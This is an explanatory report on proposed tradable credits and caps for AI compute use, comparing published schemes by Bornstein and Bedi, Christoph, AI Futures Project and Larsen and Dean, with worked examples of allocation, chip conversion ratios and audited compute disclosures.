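# Tradable Credits for Compute Use in AI Governance

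## Compute, limits on its use, and what a credit is

A compute-use credit is a tradable unit that counts towards a limit on how an AI company uses its computing power. In outline, a government, or a group of companies acting together, would limit the computing power that may go into making AI systems more capable. A company that stayed well within its limit could sell the difference as credits, and a company that exceeded its limit could buy them. No such scheme is in force. The proposals date from 2026, but governments have run similar markets for decades, including in leaded petrol and carbon emissions.

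### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop or run AI. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A large training run, in which a model learns from data, can use thousands of these chips in one data centre.

There are two common ways to count it. A FLOP is one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, on numbers with a decimal point. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. To get from hours to operations, multiply by the seconds in an hour, by the chip's top speed, and by the fraction of that speed that the work actually reaches:

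FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × top speed (FLOP per second) × fraction reached

A thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for ten hours at 40% of that speed, use 10,000 GPU-hours and perform 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP. If they run at 80% instead, the GPU-hours stay the same but the number of operations doubles. A lab can therefore do more computation under a GPU-hour limit by using its chips more efficiently, but not under a FLOP limit.

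Hours also need a conversion between chips, because Nvidia's B200 gets through more work in an hour than the older H100. If a regulator counted one B200 as two H100s, 500 hours on B200s would go into the books as 1,000 H100-equivalent hours. (The ratio is invented. Setting a real one would be part of the regulator's job, and labs with new chips would care a good deal about the answer.)

### What a lab does with its chips

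A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, can use the same chip for capabilities R&D, external inference, or safety research, or leave it idle. Capabilities R&D covers training, experiments, and the lab's internal use of its own models when these make AI systems more capable. External inference means running finished models for outside customers, which brings in revenue. Safety research studies and manages the risks of AI systems. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments done in advance or for monitoring models while they run.

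Counting idle chips changes the share of a lab's compute that goes to each use. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, of which 70 serve customers, 20 do research and 10 are idle. External inference uses 70% of all its chips, or 78% of those running. If the law required at least 75%, the lab would comply only if idle chips were excluded.

The uses are also hard to separate. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Serving customers can contribute to development too. A lab could train its next model on logs of customer conversations, or buy training data that an outside firm generated with the lab's models.

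### Why regulators look to compute, and to its use

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), written by nineteen authors at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the fullest early case for regulating compute. It gave four reasons why compute is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips because it fills a building and draws a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Anyone with the records can count compute. Finally, a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

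By then, governments had already paid for domestic computing capacity, subsidised access for organisations outside the big technology companies, and restricted chip exports to rival countries. These measures affect who gets the chips. Once an American lab has lawfully bought its chips, export controls don't affect whether it uses them to serve customers or to train a more powerful model. Sastry and colleagues did list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things policymakers might do by steering compute, though they disagreed about which of their listed mechanisms would be desirable.

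In 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. It wants pacing mainly to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The group would be willing to start with American rules and widen them later. It answers the objection about China by arguing that a slower American frontier would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced work to steal. That argument applies only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying rather than on Chinese labs' own inventions.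 The group describes its proposals as tentative and says it developed them in most of a week.

The main advantage of limiting compute use rather than the number of chips is that labs can keep earning money. A lab that has to cut back on capabilities R&D can use its spare chips to serve customers. It can also give some of them to safety research, which often lacks compute more than anything else. A limit on the number of chips would restrict all three activities.

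The 2024 case for governing compute only partly applies to limits on its use. A regulator can see a data centre from outside and count the chips in it, but can't tell from either what the chips are working on. Use is also harder to block than sales. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, but a lab that already has one can switch it from serving customers to training by changing the software. This is why AI Futures Project would prefer to put outside auditors in the companies, with the sort of access that trusted employees have. Sastry and colleagues had already listed progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of any compute policy, and a fixed amount of compute does yield more capability as methods improve.

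### Caps, floors and the units a company can trade

A cap is the most compute that may go to a use, and a floor is the least that must. Floors on some uses can act as a cap on the rest. AI Futures Project's post gives example floors of 70% of a lab's compute for external inference and 25% for safety research, which leave at most 5% for capabilities R&D. Either kind of limit can be a share or a fixed quantity, and the choice matters when companies are building data centres quickly. A lab that doubles its chips may double its R&D compute under a 5% cap, but a cap of 10 million GPU-hours stays the same however many chips the lab has.

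The target is the cap or floor that a company, or the whole scheme, has to meet. The baseline is the level from which a regulator measures over- or under-performance. The two are often the same number, but a regulator could require a lab to keep capabilities R&D below 30% of its compute and give it credit only for reductions below 25%, because it expects the lab would have reached 25% anyway.

What companies trade comes in two forms, and people mix them up constantly.

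An allowance is a right, issued in advance under a cap, to use one unit of compute for the purpose the cap limits. Suppose a regulator issues Company A 10 million allowances before the year begins, each good for one GPU-hour of capabilities R&D. The company may then use 10 million GPU-hours for that R&D, plus one for each allowance it buys and minus one for each it sells.

A credit is a unit that a company earns by doing better than its target or baseline. Company B, for example, gets nothing in advance. At the end of the year, an auditor finds that it used 2 million fewer GPU-hours for capabilities R&D than its target, and the regulator issues it 2 million credits. Another company that has exceeded its own target can buy these credits and count them towards meeting it.

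The timing is the visible difference. The more important one is what holds the total down. With allowances the regulator fixes the total when it decides how many to issue, and no amount of trading can add to it. Credits can give the same guarantee, under conditions. Write T for each company's target in GPU-hours and U for what it uses. A seller can offer at most T − U, and a buyer can exceed its T only by what it has bought, so across all the companies in a given year:

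sum of U ≤ sum of T

Trading moves slack between companies without adding to it, but only if every seller has a fixed target in GPU-hours. If the targets are shares, the sum on the right grows whenever companies install more chips. If a company without a target can earn credits, somebody has to estimate how much compute it would have used otherwise, and if that estimate is too generous, the company can sell credits for savings it didn't make.

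Both kinds of unit need a register, which is a set of accounts showing who holds which units. A sale changes two entries in the register but need not change how either company uses its chips. When a company uses a unit to meet its target, the keeper of the register retires it, which means permanently cancelling it so that no company can use it again. "Compute-use credit" means either an allowance or a credit where the difference between them does not matter.

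### Cloud vouchers, rented chips and GPU futures

Several products already on sale, or nearly so, have easily confused names. A cloud voucher is a prepaid or subsidised balance for buying computing time, and cloud companies tend to call these balances credits. Rented chip time is the computing itself. Newcomer's *Can AI compute be traded like a commodity?* describes one broker, Ornn, that routes GPU capacity from data centres and specialist cloud firms to startups willing to pay for short contracts.

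A compute-use credit gives a lab permission to use compute but doesn't supply it, whereas vouchers and rentals provide access to compute. A lab that had reached its cap could rent ten thousand more chips and still have no right to train a model on them.

GPU futures are further removed, since they concern only the price of access. A future is a contract on what something will cost at a later date. CME Group (2026), which runs several large American futures exchanges, announced in May that it would list the first futures on compute, so that AI developers, cloud companies and traders could manage the risk of changing prices. Each contract represents one month's rent of a single H100 or B200 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). The contracts settle in cash, without delivery of a chip, based on rental price indexes from Silicon Data, a New York firm. If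 the index is $2 an hour when a developer buys a contract and $2.50 when it ends, the developer collects $360 for a 720-hour month, which offsets the higher rent it now pays. A data centre operator might take the other side, giving up that gain in return for a steady income.

The October launch did not happen because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for such contracts, extended its review in September and then asked for more time. On 4 November, CME agreed to a further 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Trading will therefore start in early 2027 at the earliest. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival group, plans futures on Ornn's price index, but Newcomer found that it also lacked approval. It is unclear whether any similar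 product already trades. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi had one on offer, according to *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, later listed Kalshi among the firms that had only announced plans.

The CFTC's reasons for hesitating over compute derivatives apply partly to credits. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary view that buyers and sellers mostly set rents in private deals, that a few dominant firms may have the power to move prices, and that compute may not yet be uniform enough to trade as a commodity. Private rents are a problem for price indexes, but a credit scheme could do without those because it counts hours or operations. Lack of uniformity is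 a problem for both futures and credits, though a regulator issuing credits can impose a conversion table, while a futures exchange has to find a standard that traders will accept. Any power that large firms have over compute prices would extend to a credit market, because the companies with the most chips would probably be the biggest buyers and sellers there too.

Holders could also save credits, which they cannot do with chip time. If a GPU sits idle for an hour, its owner cannot sell that hour later. An unused credit is an entry in a register and lasts as long as the rules allow.

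## What the published proposals would limit and trade

Two proposals from 2026 would create tradable allowances for using compute, one for the inference that companies run for customers and the other for large training runs. AI Futures Project has also proposed limits on how labs use compute, in August and again in November, but without trading. The proposals are meant to prevent different harms, so an hour spent serving customers would use up an allowance under the inference scheme but help a lab comply with AI Futures Project's August rules.

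### Allowances for inference

In *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a trading scheme modelled on carbon markets. They object to the AI industry's reliance on using more resources to get better results, arguing that academics and small companies can't afford the chips and that the electricity use does growing damage to the environment. Each year, a governing body would give allowances to every company whose computing exceeds a set number of FLOP. Each allowance would cover a fixed amount of power used for inference. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and those that exceeded their allowances would face heavy penalties.

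The scheme leaves training alone. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would hurt research, and they cite studies that blame inference for an outsized share of AI's emissions. Companies would get their allowances free, because they might move abroad if they had to pay. They wouldn't all get the same number, since an equal split would probably force a company the size of OpenAI to turn customers away. The governing body would work out each company's allowances, A, from a formula that carbon markets already use:

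A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi would measure as the FLOP it uses. B is the benchmark, the energy that the regulator thinks one FLOP ought to take. Multiplying the two gives the energy the company would need if it ran at benchmark efficiency. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. The regulator could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower, say, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or behaved like a monopolist. (The paper gives the benchmark in watts per FLOP. Watts measure power, and the sums need energy, so the example here uses megawatt-hours.)

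Suppose the benchmark is 300 megawatt-hours per unit of inference, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. Company A ran 100 units last year on new chips that need only 240 megawatt-hours per unit. With an assistance factor of 1, it gets 100 × 300 × 1 = 30,000 allowances, uses 24,000 to do the same work again, and has 6,000 to sell. Company B ran 50 units on older chips that need 400 megawatt-hours per unit. With the same factor, it gets 15,000 allowances, needs 20,000, and has to buy 5,000. If the regulator set B's factor at 0.8 because its power comes from coal, B would get 12,000 and have to buy 8,000.

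With both factors at 1, the two companies need 44,000 allowances and receive 45,000, so the price would fall towards zero. A stricter benchmark would prevent this. Carbon markets commonly base theirs on the most efficient 10% of producers, so most other producers receive fewer allowances than they need.

Growth in output is harder to address. If both companies double their output and the regulator updates O, the formula yields 90,000 allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of updating output with a two-year rolling average, under which allowances would follow growth with a short delay. But the EU also caps the total and uses the formula only to help divide it. Bornstein and Bedi's procedure has no cap, so the total depends on the formula after the regulator chooses a benchmark and the assistance factors.

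So the scheme limits energy per FLOP and doesn't really cap total energy. If output doubled, the regulator would have to halve the benchmark to hold total energy steady. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as companies become more efficient, and they conclude that the total number of FLOP will fall too. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company that halves its energy per FLOP can run twice as many FLOP on the same allowances. They identify much the same weakness in credit schemes, where total emissions can rise as the economy grows.

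Another problem with counting output in FLOP is that it favours efficient chips over efficient models. If Company A learns to answer the same questions from the same customers with half the computation, its measured output halves, and in time so do its allowances, which cuts its yearly surplus from 6,000 to 3,000. The formula also does little for the smallest players, the group the proposal is mainly meant to help, because a startup or university below the FLOP threshold gets no allowances and so has none to sell.

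Bornstein and Bedi do offer a proof that companies compute less under their scheme. They imagine a company choosing how much computing to do, x. More computing reduces its models' error, which they write as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each unit also costs an amount a in electricity, cooling and so on. The company wants the lowest sum of error and cost, and without a scheme it picks:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

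Now give the company allowances for F units and let it buy or sell more at a price b. Every unit it runs costs an extra b, because it has to buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. It therefore picks:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since b is above zero, the second answer is always smaller than the first. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing drops from 10 units to about 7.1.

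The second formula doesn't include F, so a company makes the same choice whether it has 5 allowances or 500. The allowance price b affects that choice just as a tax of b per unit would. The proof takes this price as given, but the price depends on how many allowances the regulator issues. Suppose a market consists of identical companies with 10 allowances each. At a price of 0.01, each company would want to run 7.1 units and sell the other 2.9 allowances, but none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to running 10 units. If the regulator issued only 8 allowances each, the price would settle at about 0.0056 and each company would run 8 units. The saving therefore depends on issuing fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use, which the allocation formula doesn't guarantee.

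The proof also covers a single year and treats F as fixed, although under the formula more computing now means more allowances later. An extra unit of inference uses up 240 of Company A's allowances and eventually brings it about 300. If the later allowances are worth as much as today's, Company A should run more inference than it would with no scheme.

### Permits for large training runs

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes limiting training instead. A regulator would use thresholds of compute and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for these runs, counted in units of compute, which they would buy at auction and could then trade. Random audits and rising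 penalties would deter cheating.

The permits are allowances, as this report uses the term. Their distinctive feature is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of people misusing its models, and the regulator would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs accordingly.

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million, and two labs each plan a training run of 10^26 FLOP, or 100 units. The first lab has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays $80 million. The second has a multiplier of 1.5, so it pays $150 million for the same amount of training. If the second lab could lower its multiplier to 1.0 by spending $20 million on security and testing, it would need 50 fewer permits and save $30 million overall. Christoph wants companies to be able to weigh safety work against other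 costs in this way, whereas at present it is mostly voluntary.

But with the multiplier, a fixed number of permits doesn't limit compute to a fixed amount. The two labs hold 230 permits between them, which would allow 287 units of training if every lab had a multiplier of 0.8, and 153 if every lab had 1.5. To hold compute constant, the regulator would have to keep changing the number of permits as the multipliers change. Christoph could argue that the thing to limit is risk, and that 287 units of training with good safeguards may be less dangerous than 153 with poor ones. That might be right, but evaluators would have to measure how much safer good safeguards make a training run, accurately enough to base permit trading on.

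Christoph argues for regulating compute because outsiders can verify it, like emissions from a smokestack, whereas regulating capabilities takes subjective judgement. But setting the multiplier also takes subjective judgement. In the example, half a point on the multiplier is worth $50 million to the second lab, which gives it a strong reason to argue with its evaluators. Timing is also a problem, because a lab needs its permits before a run starts, but nobody can test the model until the run is over. The regulator would have to rely on the lab's earlier record or correct the bill afterwards, and the article doesn't specify which.

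Christoph admits that developers might split a big run into pieces that fall below the threshold. Much capabilities R&D already consists of small pieces, such as short experiments and using existing models to write code or generate training data. This work wouldn't need a permit unless the regulator treated it as high-stakes.

Christoph's auction improves on free allocation because a lab must pay for any permits it later resells, while Company A in the earlier example got its 6,000 spare allowances free. He would spend the proceeds on auditors, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them. He also points to the EU's carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47% despite an early oversupply of permits, though other climate policies contributed to the fall.

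### Floors in August and a cap in November

AI Futures Project's limits would cover everything a frontier lab does with its chips. The August post starts with an emergency measure, a 100% floor on external inference. Labs could use their chips only to serve customers, and any chips without customers would sit idle. The group still expects some progress to continue, because labs could stockpile training data for later and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

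The floors of 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research would come next. Labs would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the floors to match.

Because safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, the group would make labs publish the results of all work they count towards the safety floor, along with nearly all the code. A lab could still use this compute time to improve its models, but it would pay for all of the work while its competitors shared the benefit. But labs might keep their best code and methods out of these experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to real systems. The group would start with a floor of around 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if labs misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once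 the arrangement seemed to be working. Labs could also meet the floor by donating compute to AI safety charities.

In November, two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), put forward a simpler proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Labs would first publish verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs), which are regular reports on how they used their compute, checked by an outside auditor. They would then move compute away from capabilities R&D until its share fell below a cap, for example 15%. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities R&D, even if it also improves safety.

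In their example, an imaginary lab spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, 19% on customers, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse and 4% on other research, and leaves 7% idle. After reallocation, capabilities R&D gets 19%, customers get 51%, and the classifiers and other research get 11% each. A 15% cap would cut capabilities R&D further, to less than a quarter of its original compute. The lab could use the rest as it liked, whereas the August floors specify the use of nearly all its compute.

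Larsen and Dean expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay this "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. The estimate depends on labs staying under the cap and on the cap starting early, only six weeks after they published the estimate.

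The August post modelled a different case, in which the floors began only when AI had fully automated software engineering. The group's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The post gave capabilities R&D 5% of compute and added the equivalent of another 5% for safety research that happened to improve capabilities. It based the speed of progress without limits on the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters. No lab has operated under limits like these, so there is no real-world data yet to check either projection against.

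### How credits could attach to the floors and the cap

Neither of these proposals includes trading. The August post lists taxes and subsidies among the alternatives to fixed limits, but not credits. Adding credits to the November cap would be fairly easy, though, because the disclosures would already show how far each lab was above or below the cap.

Suppose Lab X has 400 million GPU-hours in a year and Lab Y has 100 million, both in H100-equivalents. Under a 15% cap, X may use 60 million for capabilities R&D and Y may use 15 million. X uses 48 million and earns 12 million credits. Y uses 27 million and buys all 12 million of X's credits to cover the excess. Together they have used 75 million of their 500 million hours for capabilities R&D, which is 15%.

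The credits have to be in GPU-hours. X was 3 percentage points under its cap and Y was 12 points over, but both gaps are the same number of hours because X is four times Y's size. If labs could trade percentage points one for one, a lab of Y's size could cut its R&D by 10 points, or 10 million hours, and sell those points to a lab of X's size, which could then use an extra 40 million hours.

Credits could also work with the August floors. A lab that used 76 million of its 100 million GPU-hours to serve customers would exceed the 70% floor by 6 million and could sell 6 million credits to a lab that had missed it. The regulator would need to keep inference credits separate from safety credits. Serving customers earns money and safety research mostly doesn't, so if the credits were interchangeable, labs would serve more customers and use inference credits in place of doing safety research.

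Under the November cap, a lab that moved an hour of compute out of capabilities R&D would earn the same credit whether it used that hour to serve customers or left it idle. Under an inference floor, the lab would have to find customers for that hour before it could earn the credit.

Trading could undo some of the delay. Larsen and Dean's estimate is for a 15% cap, but in the example, Lab Y puts 27% of its compute into capabilities R&D and complies by buying credits. If Y is the leading lab, the frontier may move much faster than Larsen and Dean estimated, even though the two labs together meet the target exactly. Whether that matters depends on how much progress comes from the leader and how much from the whole industry.

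### Tradable permits in AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's own work comes closest to trading in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote its plan for permits to build compute or robots. Governments would auction the permits, and buyers could trade them freely. In the scenario, the countries in the agreement let production grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

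Writing for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox summarise a podcast interview about the plan and give a slower pace of one doubling a year. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend at a time when only 8% of Americans still have jobs. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan's chip rules, a similar scheme might follow for consumer hardware if production nearly doubled from its current level.

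These permits limit how many chips companies make, and a chip made under a permit can be used to train models or serve customers. When a permit is traded, the buyer makes chips that the seller would otherwise have made. A credit for compute use could be traded without changing who makes chips.

As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published a scheme in which one lab or country sells another its unused allowance for capabilities R&D. Bornstein and Bedi propose trading but would not limit R&D. Christoph also proposes trading, but only for the largest training runs. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting all capabilities R&D, without trading. A compute-use credit for pacing AI would have to combine parts of all three proposals.

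### One workload under four sets of rules

The parts don't fit together easily, because the authors would treat the same work in opposite ways.

| Use of compute | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | AI Futures Project, August | Larsen and Dean, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Uses up allowances | No permit needed | Counts towards the 70% floor | No limit, unless the lab trains on the results |
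| A very large training run | No allowance needed | Needs permits | Must fit in the last 5% | Counts against the 15% cap |
| Small experiments on training methods | No allowance needed | No permit needed below the threshold | Must fit in the last 5% | Counts against the 15% cap |
| Published safety research | No allowance needed | No permit needed below the threshold | Counts towards the 25% floor | No limit if it adds little to capabilities |

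Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a lab that uses a million GPU-hours to answer customers' questions would have to surrender allowances for the electricity. If credits were added to the August floors, the same million GPU-hours could earn the lab a million credits, provided it had already met the 70% floor.

The difference comes from the harm each scheme is meant to reduce. Bornstein and Bedi care about energy, so they charge for the use they think consumes the most of it. AI Futures Project cares about dangerous capabilities, and it sees inference as a profitable way to keep chips away from research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a similar view. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the institute would give companies incentives to move compute and staff from that research to inference and new applications, so that more people could use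 what AI can already do.

Each scheme could worsen the problem the other is meant to solve. If inference needs allowances and training doesn't, a company has a reason to move chips from serving customers to training. Those chips would draw much the same power as before, so part of the energy saving would disappear, and the company would be doing more of what AI Futures Project wants to limit. A floor on inference saves no electricity, because the chips keep running. It might improve access, since labs that had to serve more customers would probably cut their prices. That would help a startup that rents a model, but not a university that wants to train its own.

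A government could impose both a minimum share of compute for customers and energy allowances for inference, though this would burden the labs. Suppose a lab with 100 million GPU-hours had to spend 70% of them on customers but had energy allowances for only 50 million hours of inference. It could buy allowances for another 20 million hours. Or it could switch off chips until its total fell to about 71 million hours, so that 50 million made up 70%. That would reduce its research as well as its other work.

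Concern about jobs would lead to rules on deployment as well as research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 blog post by felipecalerof, proposes restricting compute for AI research and taxing the deployment of models according to their capability. One of the dangers it covers is social instability from mass unemployment, which would come from AI systems in use across the economy, not from models still in training.

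## How compute use would be measured, classified and checked

Before Lab X can sell its 12 million credits to Lab Y, someone has to verify that X used 12 million fewer GPU-hours for capabilities R&D than its cap allowed. That requires a common unit, a rule for deciding which work counts as capabilities R&D, and an auditor who can examine the records behind the totals.

### Choosing a unit

Existing AI laws tend to count FLOP. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). When officials drafted that law, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Labs now also use a lot of compute to generate training data, teach one model from another's output, and train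 models to reason. A FLOP count for credits would have to cover these uses too. It would also need a conversion table for number formats, because an operation on 4-bit numbers takes much less work than one on 16-bit numbers, and newer chips get part of their speed from the shorter formats.

GPU-hours are easier to record. A lab's scheduling software can log which chips ran a job and for how long, and an auditor can compare the total with the number of chips the lab has.

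Electricity is the easiest quantity to measure from outside, since data centres have meters. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the company's annual power figures, assuming that its purchases each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. But the same chip takes different amounts of power in different buildings. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, then by a factor for cooling and other overheads, which averaged 1.14 in specialised AI data centres in 2023 and 1.43 in American data centres generally. The total is about 1,450 watts per chip in a specialised AI data centre and 1,820 in an average American one. If credits counted electricity, a lab could earn them without computing less, by moving its research to a better-cooled building.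 Power readings are more useful as a check on logs of compute use, because an auditor could investigate any large gap between the two.

Larsen and Dean choose to measure compute use in "quality-adjusted" GPU-hours, such as H100-equivalents. Researchers already count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Converting between chips is difficult because the right ratio depends on the work they do.

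### How a conversion ratio changes a lab's balance

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The index models AI agents working with long stretches of earlier text in memory and little new text to process. On that work, one Nvidia GB300 does as much as eight H200s. The GB300's lead in peak 8-bit operations is far smaller, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so the two would count as equal on peak speed but not on inference performance.

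Two hypothetical labs face a 15% cap on capabilities R&D. In a year, Lab P uses 20 million GB300-hours to serve customers and 10 million H200-hours for R&D. Lab Q uses the chips the other way round, with 4 million GB300-hours for R&D and 60 million H200-hours for customers. The regulator converts all use to H200-hours. The table shows each lab's balance, in millions of credits, under three conversion ratios. The ratio of 2.5 is a round number that approximates the difference in the chips' peak speeds.

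| One GB300-hour counts as | Lab P | Lab Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 H200-hours | 1.0 short | 0.5 to sell |
| 4 H200-hours | 3.5 to sell | 4.6 short |
| 8 H200-hours | 15.5 to sell | 18.2 short |

At a ratio of 2.5, P has a total of 60 million hours and may use 9 million of them for R&D, but it has used 10 million. At a ratio of 8, its total is 170 million hours and its cap is 25.5 million, so the same 10 million hours of R&D leave it with 15.5 million credits. Q is therefore the seller at the lower ratio and P at the higher one, even though neither lab has changed what it does.

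The middle row is included because measured performance can differ from modelled performance. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch AI tested a GB300 on the Kimi K3 model, the chip reached about half the speed the index predicted. If the H200 fell short of its predicted speed by a smaller proportion, the true ratio for this model would be between 4 and 8.

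Under a cap set as a share, a regulator should use one ratio for all uses of a chip. Counting a GB300-hour as 2.5 when it goes to research and 8 when it goes to customers would give each hour of customer work more than three times the weight of an hour of research. A lab with only GB300s could then spend 36% of its hours on capabilities R&D and report 15%. A single ratio is cruder but avoids this problem, and its value doesn't affect the share reported by a lab that has only one kind of chip.

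Few large labs are in that position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Even a perfect ratio would not show whether a group of chips can train a frontier model. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 frontier chips, closely connected in a few data centres that can host very large training runs. The other has perhaps 50,000 frontier chips and many weaker ones. In a credit market, a lab could earn credits by no longer using old, scattered chips for research, even if those chips could never have trained a frontier model. It could then sell the credits to a lab that uses them on its best cluster.

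### From logs to a disclosure

Larsen and Dean want a lab to begin the VCAD procedure by logging all its compute use in a database. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, the lab would add the code, the datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the work started. For inference, it would add the model, the amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training. It would also keep the inference transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to retain any data.

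The lab then converts the hours to one unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. There are too many logs for people to read them all. In August, for example, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Larsen and Dean would therefore have AI classify much of the work and staff classify some of it by hand. Next, the lab estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

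Their example produces the following disclosure. For a lab with 100 million GPU-hours, each percentage point is a million hours.

| Use | Share of compute | Counts towards the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | Yes |
| Serving customers | 19% | No |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | Yes |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | No |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | No |
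| Idle | 7% | No |

The lab's capabilities total is 66 million hours. Under a 15% cap, it would have to cut 51 million of those hours or cover them with credits.

Newly delivered chips need a separate rule. If the regulator includes idle chips in the total it uses to calculate the cap, a lab that receives 20 million hours' worth of new chips would be allowed to do 3 million more hours of R&D on its old chips before switching on any of the new ones. The regulator could avoid this by counting chips only from the day they first run a job.

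Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks with the conversion ratios, the methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This is a decent test for big mistakes. If 10% of the compute classified as non-capabilities really belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misplaced project 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, the chance would be only 45% in any one report, but at least one such project would be close to certain to appear over a year's 26 reports. The test works only if readers can recognise a misplaced project from its description.

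### Work that fits two categories

Research that helps both safety and capabilities is the hardest to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and will also make it a better product. Larsen and Dean count all such work as capabilities R&D. They admit that they can't define that category precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as no lab can get large capability gains from compute that falls outside it.

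Anthropic has already had to separate safety research from capability research. According to Soni, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, and the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic described these figures as conservative because it had counted work as capability research when it served both purposes equally. Under that rule, work that mostly serves safety but helps capabilities a little could presumably still count as safety, whereas Larsen and Dean would put it under the cap. If 6 million of a lab's 10 million hours of safety research had such a side benefit, its credit balance would differ by 6 million depending on which rule the regulator adopted.

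The August rule requires labs to publish the work they count as safety research, so auditors don't have to make this judgement. However, labs may then keep their best code out of that work. AI Futures Project would soften the rule by letting researchers ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still published.

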